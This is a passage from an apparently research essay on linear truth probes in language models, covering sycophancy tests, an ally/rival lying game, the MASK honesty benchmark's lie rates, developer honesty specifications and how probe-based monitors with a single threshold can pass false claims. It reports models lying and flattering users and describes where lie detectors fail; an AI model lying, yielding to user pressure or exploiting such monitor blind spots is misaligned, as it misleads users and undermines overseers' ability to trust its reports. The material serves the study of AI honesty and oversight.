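
Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on their five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on two further tests. One test was about sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed expertise ("I have a PhD in Theoretical Physics from Princeton") and preferred a particular option. They compared replies in which the model switched to the user's option with replies in which it had already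 chosen that option the first time.

Both replies agree with the user, so a probe that tracked the user's opinion would score them equally and have an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that tracked the model's original judgment should have a much higher AUROC. The results changed little when the test was restricted to questions the model had first answered correctly.

The result of 0.55 is uncertain evidence for acceptance, because the user's opinion may sometimes have changed the model's estimate of the right answer. A physicist's opinion about physics is a reasonable thing to weigh, and the model switched less often when it had been confident. The probes may also have been less accurate on replies that name an option by its letter, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they did better in the base models, before the training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on all the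 kinds except ethical truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Chat training seems to move sycophantic answers further from ordinary falsehoods in the model's representations. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly.

In the other test, a true or false statement followed the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues labelled the false statements honest, since the user had asked for them, and the true ones lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC was again close to 0.5, which fits neither pattern.

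A mixture of the two would explain it. Suppose that the first number in each activation represents whether a statement is true, and the second whether it is expected:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Request for falsehoods | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A difference-of-means probe trained with the ordinary prompt points along (1, 1). It gives every statement in the bottom row a score of 0, because truth and expectation cancel.

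Transfer in the other direction suggests that the literal truth of a statement still matters after the request for falsehoods. A probe trained on the inverted set learned to give false statements high scores, and it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. With its sign reversed, it ranks ordinary true statements above false ones with an AUROC of about 0.72. The explanation in the table above predicts 0.5 in both directions, so it can't be complete.

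Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from three specific rivals. They built one test for each:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer next.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express it.
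- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer appears in square ones.

Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three. So the activations contain a direction that separates truth from these alternatives, and the earlier probes missed it mainly because of their training data.

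These tests still can't separate truth from what the model normally accepts. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect falsehoods that contradict what the model usually says, so they kept only questions that it answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. This excludes any popular error that the model repeats, where its usual answer differs from the truth.

### Why compliant examples can't settle the question

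In some of these tests, a probe fails because two labels were identical in its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt tells a model that a secret bit is 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival:

| Secret bit | Speaker | Prescribed answer |
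|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |

With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on ally trials to detect the truth is therefore the same probe, weight for weight, as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. When we apply it to rival trials, its two AUROCs must satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

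In rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the secret bit, so the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one. Both compare every rival trial whose secret bit is 1 with every rival trial whose secret bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is the share of these pairs in which the trial with bit 1 scores higher, and the AUROC for the prescribed answer is the share in which the trial with bit 0 scores higher. A tie counts as half for each.

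The identity holds for any scores, even random ones, so we can't learn anything about the model from it, but we can use it to interpret a low score. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model then lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. This is the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so it does not show that the model had hidden the truth.

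A probe trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations. A weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role could not produce this result, because the bit is 1 in the first and third rows of the table and 0 in the other two, and no such sum separates those pairs. The model's activations must therefore contain other information about the bit.

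The mixed probe may have been reading a leftover copy of the bit, which is given outright in the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, so it wasn't reading a copied word. But the models in this version lied to rivals only some of the time. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so we can't attribute all of its advantage to separating the labels.

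Training on ally trials doesn't always produce a probe for the prescribed answer. In two models that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same set of rival trials in Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfectly accurate on ally trials, but their AUROCs for truth on the rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. When two labels agree on a set of examples, we can't tell from those examples which label a probe will predict when they disagree.

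Truth and acceptance also coincide in datasets of uncontroversial statements. If we train a probe on one of these datasets and test it on a set where all the true statements are unpopular and all the false ones are popular, its AUROC for acceptance will be one minus its AUROC for truth. We can't predict from the training data which will be higher. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes may not measure truth.

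### Beliefs from the past

Old scientific mistakes are one source of false statements that many people accepted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) collects claims for 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, a language model wrote false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The paper also includes false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected, and true claims that the character would have accepted.

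A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements gave these average truth scores in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Statement | Average truth score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | +0.41 |
| False, but accepted at the time | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −0.97 |

The old beliefs scored no higher than the other false claims, so the probe wasn't following what people in the period accepted. The model seems to represent that acceptance separately. A second probe was 95.2% accurate at telling false claims a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, and its cosine similarity to the truth direction was −0.003. The researchers take this to show that being accepted in an era is distinct from being true. The truth scores are better evidence for this than the cosine similarity, because Ying and colleagues found plain cosines near zero even between probes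 that transferred almost perfectly.

These results don't rule out the possibility that the probe tracks what people currently accept. Hardly anyone believes in the aether today, and modern books describe it as a mistake, so a probe that tracked either truth or current acceptance would give it a low score. A better test would use errors that are still popular, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Even then, the model's training data probably includes many corrections by careful writers, so a low score would fit a probe that tracks what a reliable speaker would say as well as one that tracks truth.

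Sturgeon and colleagues also had the model play the characters. When a system prompt described the character, truth scores fell for every type of statement, but they fell less for the character's false beliefs (0.91) than for the false claims the character would have rejected (1.88). The scores therefore respond to what the current speaker would say, but the effect is small compared with the difference between true and false statements. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model to answer in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Fine-tuning on harmful advice raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, so the method can detect larger changes.

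When a user challenged them, the fine-tuned models defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims from the same period.

### How earlier text changes truth scores

A conversation can have a much larger effect than a system prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe in Gemma 3 27B on yes–no science questions, each paired with both its right and its wrong answer (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two exchanges with reversed answers. After this, the probe scored wrong answers to new questions above right ones.

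The probe might have learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained another probe on data that included opposite-day examples, much like Jayabahu's mixed training. This probe still reversed during two longer conversations, but only on the topics under discussion. After a conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, the probe scored false answers to related questions above true ones, but its scores for basic science hardly changed. A conversation written by a different model also caused the reversal, but a science-fiction story presented as a story had much less effect.

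We would expect this reversal if the direction followed what the current speaker would say, but not if it followed truth. The result may differ from the one for historical characters because the model's own earlier replies in these conversations repeatedly assert the claims. The studies also used different models and probes. The conversation about chakras is the clearer evidence, because the other was about whether the model is conscious, where it is debatable which answers are true.

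Earlier text should sometimes change a truth score. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true if the text before it says the children are playing in water. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond sensibly to such premises. One of their datasets pairs school science questions with answers and relevant premises. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere counts against "June" as the month with the shortest days.

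A logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained without premises, gave an average probability of 0.78 to answers that the premises supported and 0.24 to answers that they contradicted. However, premises whose letters had been replaced with random characters changed the probabilities by about as much, on average, as the real premises did. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this error. A change in truth score after adding text is therefore weak evidence that the model has processed the text's meaning, unless we compare it with the effect of irrelevant text.

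Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model relies on what a prompt asserts about a premise or on its own evaluation of it. They labelled the same premises "correct" in some prompts and "incorrect" in others. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B responded more to these labels than those of the base version. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. This could be a mistake for a factual claim, but it is often right for the rules of a game, because players can choose which rules to use.

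### What probe studies of conventions exist

Nobody seems to have published a probe study of spelling, etiquette, law or units of measurement. There are probe studies of one board game and of grammar, but they don't compare conventional correctness with factual truth.

OthelloGPT is a small model with 25 million parameters that learned to predict Othello moves from random legal games. Nobody gave it the rules, but over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), one linear probe separates legal from illegal moves and another identifies which of three kinds of violation an illegal move commits, so the model represents why a move is illegal as well as whether it is.

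OthelloGPT can't show whether conventional and factual correctness share a direction, because it was not trained on any factual statements. It also can't show whether a probe is detecting what the rules allow or what is expected, because every game in its training data followed the same rules, so the legal moves were exactly the moves to expect.

Research on grammar controls for expectation better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on grammatical sentences to which a model assigned low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigned high probability. A probe that tracked only probability should then perform at chance on new sentences. Wang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their grammar probe's scores and sentence probability, so grammaticality in their models is not just probability. But a grammar probe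 classifies sentences by form, and a false sentence such as "Paris is in Egypt" can be grammatical.

In one of von Klinski and colleagues' role-play questions, the model answers "Does British law permit only one political party?" as a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers count "yes" as false, which is right for the real United Kingdom, but the Party member may be right about the law in the novel. The dataset therefore treats a different convention in the same way as a different belief, such as a flat-earther's mistaken belief about the shape of the Earth.

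Other studies have varied conventions but examined only what models write. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) covers old and new versions of Chinese civil law, and *CrossLex* (2026) matches legal problems across China, California and Germany. Both could supply sentences for a probe study. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) is a reason for caution about etiquette, because a probe can't detect a difference that the model never learned.

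### An experiment that would separate the candidates

The missing experiment would keep a sentence fixed and change the convention that governs it. Each sentence needs a partner that is correct when the first one is incorrect, and the conventions need factual controls:

| What changes | Sentence and partner | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | A car driving on the right / left is on the correct side | Sweden, 1960 | Sweden, 1970 |
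| Fact | The Sun sets in the afternoon / late evening | Stockholm, June | Stockholm, December |
| Opinion only | The continents are moving / staying still | Geologists in 1920 | Geologists in 1980 |
| Rulebook | A zel may move from d3 to h7 / h3 | Zels move along rows and columns | Zels move diagonally |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the first version of the sentence is false in the first setting and true in the second. The continents were moving in both years, but most geologists rejected the idea in 1920 and accepted it by 1980. The zel is an invented game piece, so nobody has an opinion about how it moves. The model would have to work out the answer from the rule, so the probe can't just find a copy of it in the prompt.

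Names and dates could raise or lower truth scores for irrelevant reasons, as the random characters did. To cancel this effect, the researcher can subtract the partner's change from the sentence's change. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sentence's truth scores in the two settings, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the partner's, the effect of the change is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_2 - s_1) - (r_2 - r_1)\big].$$

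Suppose that mentioning 1970 raises every score by 2. If the score for the sentence about driving on the right rises from −1 to 3 and its partner's score stays at 1, then Δ = ½(4 − 0) = 2. Without the irrelevant rise, the first score would have gone from −1 to 1 and the second from 1 to −1, so Δ would still be ½(2 − (−2)) = 2.

A further condition would change only the speaker, attributing the same well-known truths and falsehoods to either a careful encyclopedia or a notorious hoaxer. The persona hypothesis predicts higher scores for the encyclopedia's sentences, whether they are true or false. The researcher should measure this shift as the average change across true and false sentences, because it would cancel out in Δ. Describing each speaker in several ways would help rule out effects of particular words.

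The candidates make these predictions, with acceptance split into its local and general versions:

| The direction follows | Convention | Fact | Opinion only | Rulebook | Speaker only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Rises | Rises | No change | Rises | No change |
| Acceptance by the people described | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Acceptance by people in general | Rises | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
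| A reliable speaker | Rises | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises |

Changing the convention alone would show whether a direction found on facts extends to conventions at all, but it would not distinguish between these four candidates, since they all predict that scores would rise. If scores rose for the statements about sunsets but not for those about cars, the direction would probably be specific to facts, provided that the model knew about Sweden's change. The researcher should therefore ask the model each question directly and drop any that it gets wrong. The probe should be trained on ordinary factual statements and kept the same in every condition, because Jayabahu's results show that retraining it can itself create differences.

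Probe results would be harder to interpret for conventions with an official rule that many people ignore. Under the official rules of Monopoly, a property goes to auction if the player who lands on it declines to buy it, but many families skip the auction. A low probe score for "The property goes to auction" would match common practice instead of the rulebook. This might not be an error, because a family that always skips the auction arguably has its own convention.

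## What does a shared direction imply for specifying honesty?

A shared truth direction could help researchers check whether a model is honest about facts, mathematics, definitions and conventions, but developers would still have to define honesty. Honesty depends on what the speaker takes to be true, whether the speaker is sincerely asserting it, and how the listener will understand it. A truth score measures, at best, what the model takes to be true.

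### Honest mistakes and accurate lies

Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and it answers in order to inform or mislead them:

| | Answers "Canberra" | Answers "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes Canberra to be the capital** | Honest and correct | Dishonest and incorrect |
| **Takes Sydney to be the capital** | Dishonest but correct | Honest but incorrect |

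In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. For practical purposes, they treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false. It lies if it states something that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true.

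The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each pairs a proposition the researchers could check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers also asked the model about the proposition neutrally three times, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the model's answers were inconsistent, the researchers recorded that it had no belief and did not count its statement as a lie.

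Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by dodging the question. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have dodged the question, or had no consistent belief, in at least 27%.

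These results are about factual correctness. Ren and colleagues chose verifiable facts and left out opinions, obvious fiction and clear role-play, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model is equally honest about a proof or the rules of a game. Some examples do depend on a stipulated setting. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a group of examples in which the system prompt privately supplies the facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else. The researchers treat those facts as the model's beliefs, so they don't need to ask what it believes.

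### What developers ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be truthful, meaning that it "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". It should also be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and non-deceptive, which rules out misleading people with true statements or selective emphasis.

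The honesty section of the constitution draws two distinctions that partly serve the purpose of dividing claims by what makes them correct, though it doesn't make that division itself. The first is between sincere and performative assertions. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, a role-play or even a lie, Claude may write things it doesn't believe, because both it and the user know that it isn't giving its own view. The second is between endorsing a practice and answering within it. Claude isn't being deceptive if it answers "within a framework whose presumption is clear from context". For example, it can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can still ask about that.

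Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where this conflicts with official scientific or government positions, but the constitution doesn't mention that the kind of correctness matters here. The principle is reasonable for facts, since an agency can be wrong about whether a drug works. But a government can't be wrong in the same way about a speed limit it has just set, because the limit is whatever it decides.

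OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organizes the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". That description applies equally to knowledge of cities, sums and rules.

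In *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, Amouhadi (2026) objects that benchmarks such as TruthfulQA treat truth as a single target and don't separate errors of definition from errors of fact. The objection is fair for tests of accuracy, because the two kinds of error have different causes and remedies. It matters less for honesty, because a model that lies states something it takes to be false, whether the lie is about triangles or about Paris.

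### From a truth score to honesty

If honesty is the same for every kind of statement, a shared direction looks like the ideal way to specify it:

1. A shared truth direction reveals what the model takes to be true, whatever the kind of statement.
2. A model is honest if it asserts only what it takes to be true.
3. So a model is honest if everything it asserts has a high truth score.

We already have reason to doubt the first premise, because the direction may track whether a statement is accepted or what a reliable speaker would write. Even without that doubt, the argument has further problems with each kind of statement.

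A writer can stipulate an unusual definition without lying. Suppose a report begins, "In what follows, a large city is one with more than a million people." The writer is choosing a meaning for "large city", not describing how English speakers use it, so the sentence can't match or contradict what the writer believes. A probe might still give the sentence a low score because it conflicts with ordinary usage. Once the definition is in place, the writer can honestly say that Lyon isn't a large city, although most people would call it one.

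People can also use definitions to deceive. For example, a company's terms of service might define "deleted" as "hidden from the user", and its chatbot might tell customers that it has deleted their photos. The chatbot's statement is true by the company's definition, but customers will understand "deleted" in its usual sense.

If a model multiplies 23 by 47, gets 1,071 and reports it, it has made an error (the product is 1,081) but not told a lie, because it reported the result it reached. An answer to a calculation the model hasn't worked out is harder to classify. If the model gives three different answers when asked three times, it has no belief by Ren and colleagues' definition, so none of its answers counts as a lie. But if it states one of them confidently, it still breaks Anthropic's rule, which lets a model assert only what it believes. The rule "never assert what you disbelieve"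 is weaker, because it permits confident answers when the model has no belief either way.

Anyone who used a truth score to specify honesty would have to choose between requiring high scores and prohibiting only low ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the activations for true and false three-step sums overlapped heavily, so neither kind would reliably get a high or low score. The first rule could therefore make a model withhold correct answers, while the second could let it bluff.

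Mathematicians also write statements they know are false. The usual proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that it equals a fraction. That line should get a low truth score, but it isn't dishonest, because the writer is supposing it rather than asserting it.

"Cars drive on the left" is an honest answer to someone who asked about Britain, but not to someone who asked about France. A probe may be able to detect the country from the conversation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

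"Frodo carried the Ring" is true in *The Lord of the Rings* and false as history. Ying and colleagues' probes tend to give high scores to statements like this, which is appropriate when a user has asked about the plot, but the same sentence would mislead a child who has asked about real explorers. When a model writes "A dragon landed in Ohio" for a new story, it isn't reporting anything, so a low truth score wouldn't indicate dishonesty.

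It is also unclear how high a score has to be, since different types of statement can need different cut-offs. Suppose that true factual statements score 5 and false ones 2, while true sums score 1 and false ones −2. The direction separates true from false within each type, but a false factual statement scores higher than a true sum, so no single cut-off works for both.

The second premise is too weak in any case. An estate agent who praises a flat's new kitchen and doesn't mention the leaking roof may believe everything they say. Askell and Carlsmith count this kind of selective emphasis as deceptive, and they think non-deception is probably more important than truthfulness in the narrow sense. A truth score for each sentence can't detect selective emphasis, and neither can MASK, which covers only explicit falsehoods.

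### Four standards for a belief

To defend the first premise, we need a reason to think that a direction represents what a model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Similarly, when we interpret people who speak an unfamiliar language, we first assume that they are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before we consider their views on harder ones, such as monetary policy.

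*Coherence* requires consistent readings. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". If the readings differed, we wouldn't know which one was the model's belief.

*Uniformity* requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. If a direction ran from false to true for cities but from true to false for numbers, it would not be uniform, because we would have to know the subject before we could interpret a score.

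*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend the newspaper. Likewise, if they push "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, it should say that a $75 record player is cheaper than a $50 one.

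One of these examples is factual and the other is mathematical. If steering along the same direction had the predicted effect on both, this would be good evidence that the model uses a common representation for both kinds of correctness. The steering experiments described earlier used only factual questions, so they don't settle this.

### The case for a shared direction

The best argument for reading belief from one direction is that overseers most need to know what a model takes to be true when they don't know the answer. They have no reliable labels for a disputed question, so they can't train a new probe on it. If one direction separates true from false statements about cities, sums and definitions, they can train a probe on those statements and apply it to the disputed question. Herrmann and Levinstein make uniformity a standard partly for this reason.

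A shared direction could also help catch lies that behavioural tests miss. Ren and colleagues infer a model's belief from its answers when it isn't under pressure, so a model that told the same lie under every prompt would look honest but mistaken. A probe trained on uncontroversial statements might reveal that the model represented its answer as false.

Real answers also mix kinds of correctness. Consider what a shop's chatbot might tell a customer:

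> You bought the kettle on 3 March and our return period is 30 days, so you can return it until 2 April.

An answer about a shop's return deadline combines the date of purchase, which is a fact, with the return period, which is a rule the shop chose, and the deadline follows by arithmetic. If each kind of correctness had its own direction, a monitor would have to split the answer into parts and sort them before scoring them. Some statements, such as "Pluto is not a planet", are hard for philosophers to sort. A shared direction would make this splitting and sorting unnecessary.

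Finally, a shared direction would suit honesty, which depends on whether speakers accept what they assert. A shared score loses information about what makes an assertion correct, but we don't need that information to judge whether the speaker is honest.

These are good reasons to want a shared direction, but weaker reasons to think that a particular direction represents belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes a representation useful to people who measure beliefs. They accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. A direction could also work for every subject while following common opinion throughout.

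Herrmann and Levinstein saw "weak evidence against" uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that plain and negated sentences can have different truth directions. Later results for simple statements are more favourable to uniformity, though probes still transfer poorly to sums with several steps. Uniformity also allows beliefs to be in different layers, if researchers have a reliable method for identifying which layer to read for each sentence. Arithmetic's late appearance in the layers is therefore not a problem in itself if researchers can predict it.

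### Writing the frame into the proposition

The problems with countries, stories and stipulated definitions arise because we have applied the norm to sentences. People assert propositions, and the same sentence can express different ones. Herrmann and Levinstein note that most attempts to measure belief in language models have used sentences, and suggest looking for something closer to propositions.

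One could therefore reply that a single norm of honesty is enough if it takes account of the frame, which is whatever the sentence leaves unsaid about place, date, rulebook, story or the meanings of words:

> Sincerely assert a sentence in a frame only if you take it to be true when read in that frame.

Writing the frame into the sentence turns it into a claim that we can assess by itself:

| Sentence | Frame | Framed claim |
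|---|---|---|
| Cars drive on the left | Britain, 2026 | In Britain in 2026, cars drive on the left |
| Frodo carried the Ring | *The Lord of the Rings* | In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the Ring |
| Lyon isn't a large city | A report's definition | Lyon has no more than a million people |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | A 12-hour clock | Five hours after ten o'clock, it is three o'clock |

I think this reply is right that we don't need a separate kind of honesty for each kind of correctness. But it means a specification also has to cover the frame, which is a lot to ask.

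A specification has to tell the model how to identify the frame. OpenAI's revised Spec has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", which Newsroom America describes as guidance on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. A specification also needs a default for when the context doesn't help.

The listener must also share the frame. The chatbot that says "deleted" and means "hidden" asserts something true in a frame its customers don't know about. Askell and Carlsmith require the frame to be clear from context, and count an assertion as performative only if both speakers know that it is.

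Some frames must be off limits, because any falsehood is true in some frame. "The Earth is flat" is correct according to flat-Earthers, but a model shouldn't be able to defend that answer to a geography question by appealing to their beliefs. A company also can't excuse a false statement to customers by giving its chatbot a persona. Under the constitution, a company can give Claude a different name and personality but can't have it provide false information that could deceive users.

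The model also has to answer some questions outside the frame. For example, a user who has been discussing tarot may ask whether Claude thinks it works, or a user talking to a persona may sincerely ask whether it is human.

Developers could write detailed rules for all this or leave it to the model's judgment. Anthropic leans towards judgment, and *Claude's new constitution* explains that the document isn't intended as a rigid legal text. Relying on judgment makes it easier to handle frames that nobody anticipated, but it makes honesty harder to measure, since researchers who want to compare a model's statement with its belief must first decide which proposition it was asserting.

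Frames also make probing harder, because the added names and dates can shift truth scores for irrelevant reasons. Stating the frame doesn't fix calculations that the model gets wrong or never completes, so a specification needs to require calibration in addition to the framed norm.

### Two pints and a litre

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot whether two pints of milk is more than a litre, and it answers "Yes". It has asserted a vague claim:

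> Two pints of milk is more than a litre.

A pint is about 568 millilitres in Britain and about 473 in the United States. Two pints is therefore about 1,136 millilitres in Britain, which is more than a litre, but only about 946 in the United States, which is less. The date could matter as well, since Britain adopted its present pint by an act of 1824. If the user is in Britain today, we can write the frame into the claim:

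> Two pints of milk, by the measure now used in Britain, is more than a litre.

This claim depends on a convention about the size of a pint and on some simple arithmetic. We can now judge the answer "Yes" in different circumstances:

| How the chatbot came to answer "Yes" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It correctly took the user to be in Britain | Honest and correct |
| It took the user to be in Britain, but the user was in Boston | An honest mistake about the frame |
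| It knew the user was in Boston but used the British pint without saying so | Deceptive, although true of British pints |
| It used the American pint but doubled 473 and got 1,046 | An honest mistake in arithmetic |
| It used the American pint and got 946 | A lie |

A probe that scored the vague claim without the conversation would give it the same score every time. If the probe also used the conversation, it might detect that the chatbot had calculated 946 millilitres and answered "Yes" anyway. To detect the unannounced switch to British pints, its score would have to depend on whether the claim was true for the pint the user meant, not just the one the chatbot used.

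If the chatbot doesn't know where the user is, it can answer that two pints is more than a litre in Britain and slightly less in the United States. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI now similarly wants its models to cover all the possibilities when a question is ambiguous, where they can.

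## Where could a single truth score mislead oversight?

A single truth score could mislead overseers even if it separated true from false perfectly within each kind of statement. If definitions score higher overall than factual claims, a cut-off that works for factual claims can let false definitions through. When a claim depends on both a fact and a rule, a low score doesn't show which is wrong. Existing detectors also sometimes respond to something other than truth, such as whether an answer complies with an instruction.

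### From a score to an alarm

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to catch worrying behaviour early enough for software or a person to step in. A truth score could fit into such a system like this:

1. The model writes a claim, and a probe computes a truth score from the activations.
2. Software compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the software raises an alarm and holds the answer back.
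4. A human reviewer checks the claim, then releases it, corrects it or starts an investigation.

Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini models. A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Running the best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify each request. The researchers also tested a version with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. This version sent 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

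Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms the most weight when they chose their thresholds. Suppose a model makes 100,000 claims, 100 of which are false, and a monitor catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the true claims. The reviewer gets 1,099 alarms, and 999 of them are false. The team will be tempted to lower the threshold, which lets more false claims through.

### One threshold for two kinds

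Suppose that a probe gives these truth scores to empirical and definitional statements:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Empirical** | 1 | −2 |
| **Definitional** | 4 | 1 |

The score perfectly separates true from false statements within each kind, but no single threshold gets all four groups right. With a threshold of 0, the monitor classifies every empirical statement correctly but passes every false definition, because those score 1. Raising the threshold to 2 stops the false definitions but flags every true empirical statement.

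To find the pooled AUROC, we compare every true statement with every false one. If the four groups are the same size, there are four equally common pairings:

| True statement | False statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical, 1 | Empirical, −2 | 1 |
| Empirical, 1 | Definitional, 1 | 0.5, a tie |
| Definitional, 4 | Empirical, −2 | 1 |
| Definitional, 4 | Definitional, 1 | 1 |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1}{4} = 0.875$$

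An overseer who saw only this figure might think that the probe makes occasional mistakes on difficult statements. Reporting the results for each kind reveals the real problem:

| | AUROC | False statements passed at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1 | 0% |
| Definitional | 1 | 100% |
| Pooled | 0.875 | 50% |

The second column matters most. A report that gave only the AUROC for each kind would show two perfect scores and miss the problem.

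The pooled figure looks even better when definitions are rare. If a share $p$ of both the true and the false statements are definitional, the tied pairing makes up $p(1-p)$ of all pairs and loses half a point each time, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$, the AUROC is 0.955, but the monitor still passes every false definition.

With a second threshold, the monitor could send every statement scoring between 0 and 2 to a reviewer. The reviewer would catch the false definitions but would also have to check every true empirical statement. In the balanced example, the reviewer would have to check half of everything the model says.

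These scores are invented, and most published results are AUROCs, so we don't know how far apart the scales of definitional and empirical statements are. But Bürger and colleagues found that different types of statement need different cut-offs, and a badly placed cut-off can make classification inaccurate even when the ranking is good. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them didn't, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger when the conclusion did follow, with an AUROC of 0.89. Shifting the cut-off by a fixed amount, chosen using other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This cut-off applied to the model's own answers, not to a probe, but a misplaced cut-off lowers a probe's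 accuracy in the same way.

### Claims that depend on a fact and a rule

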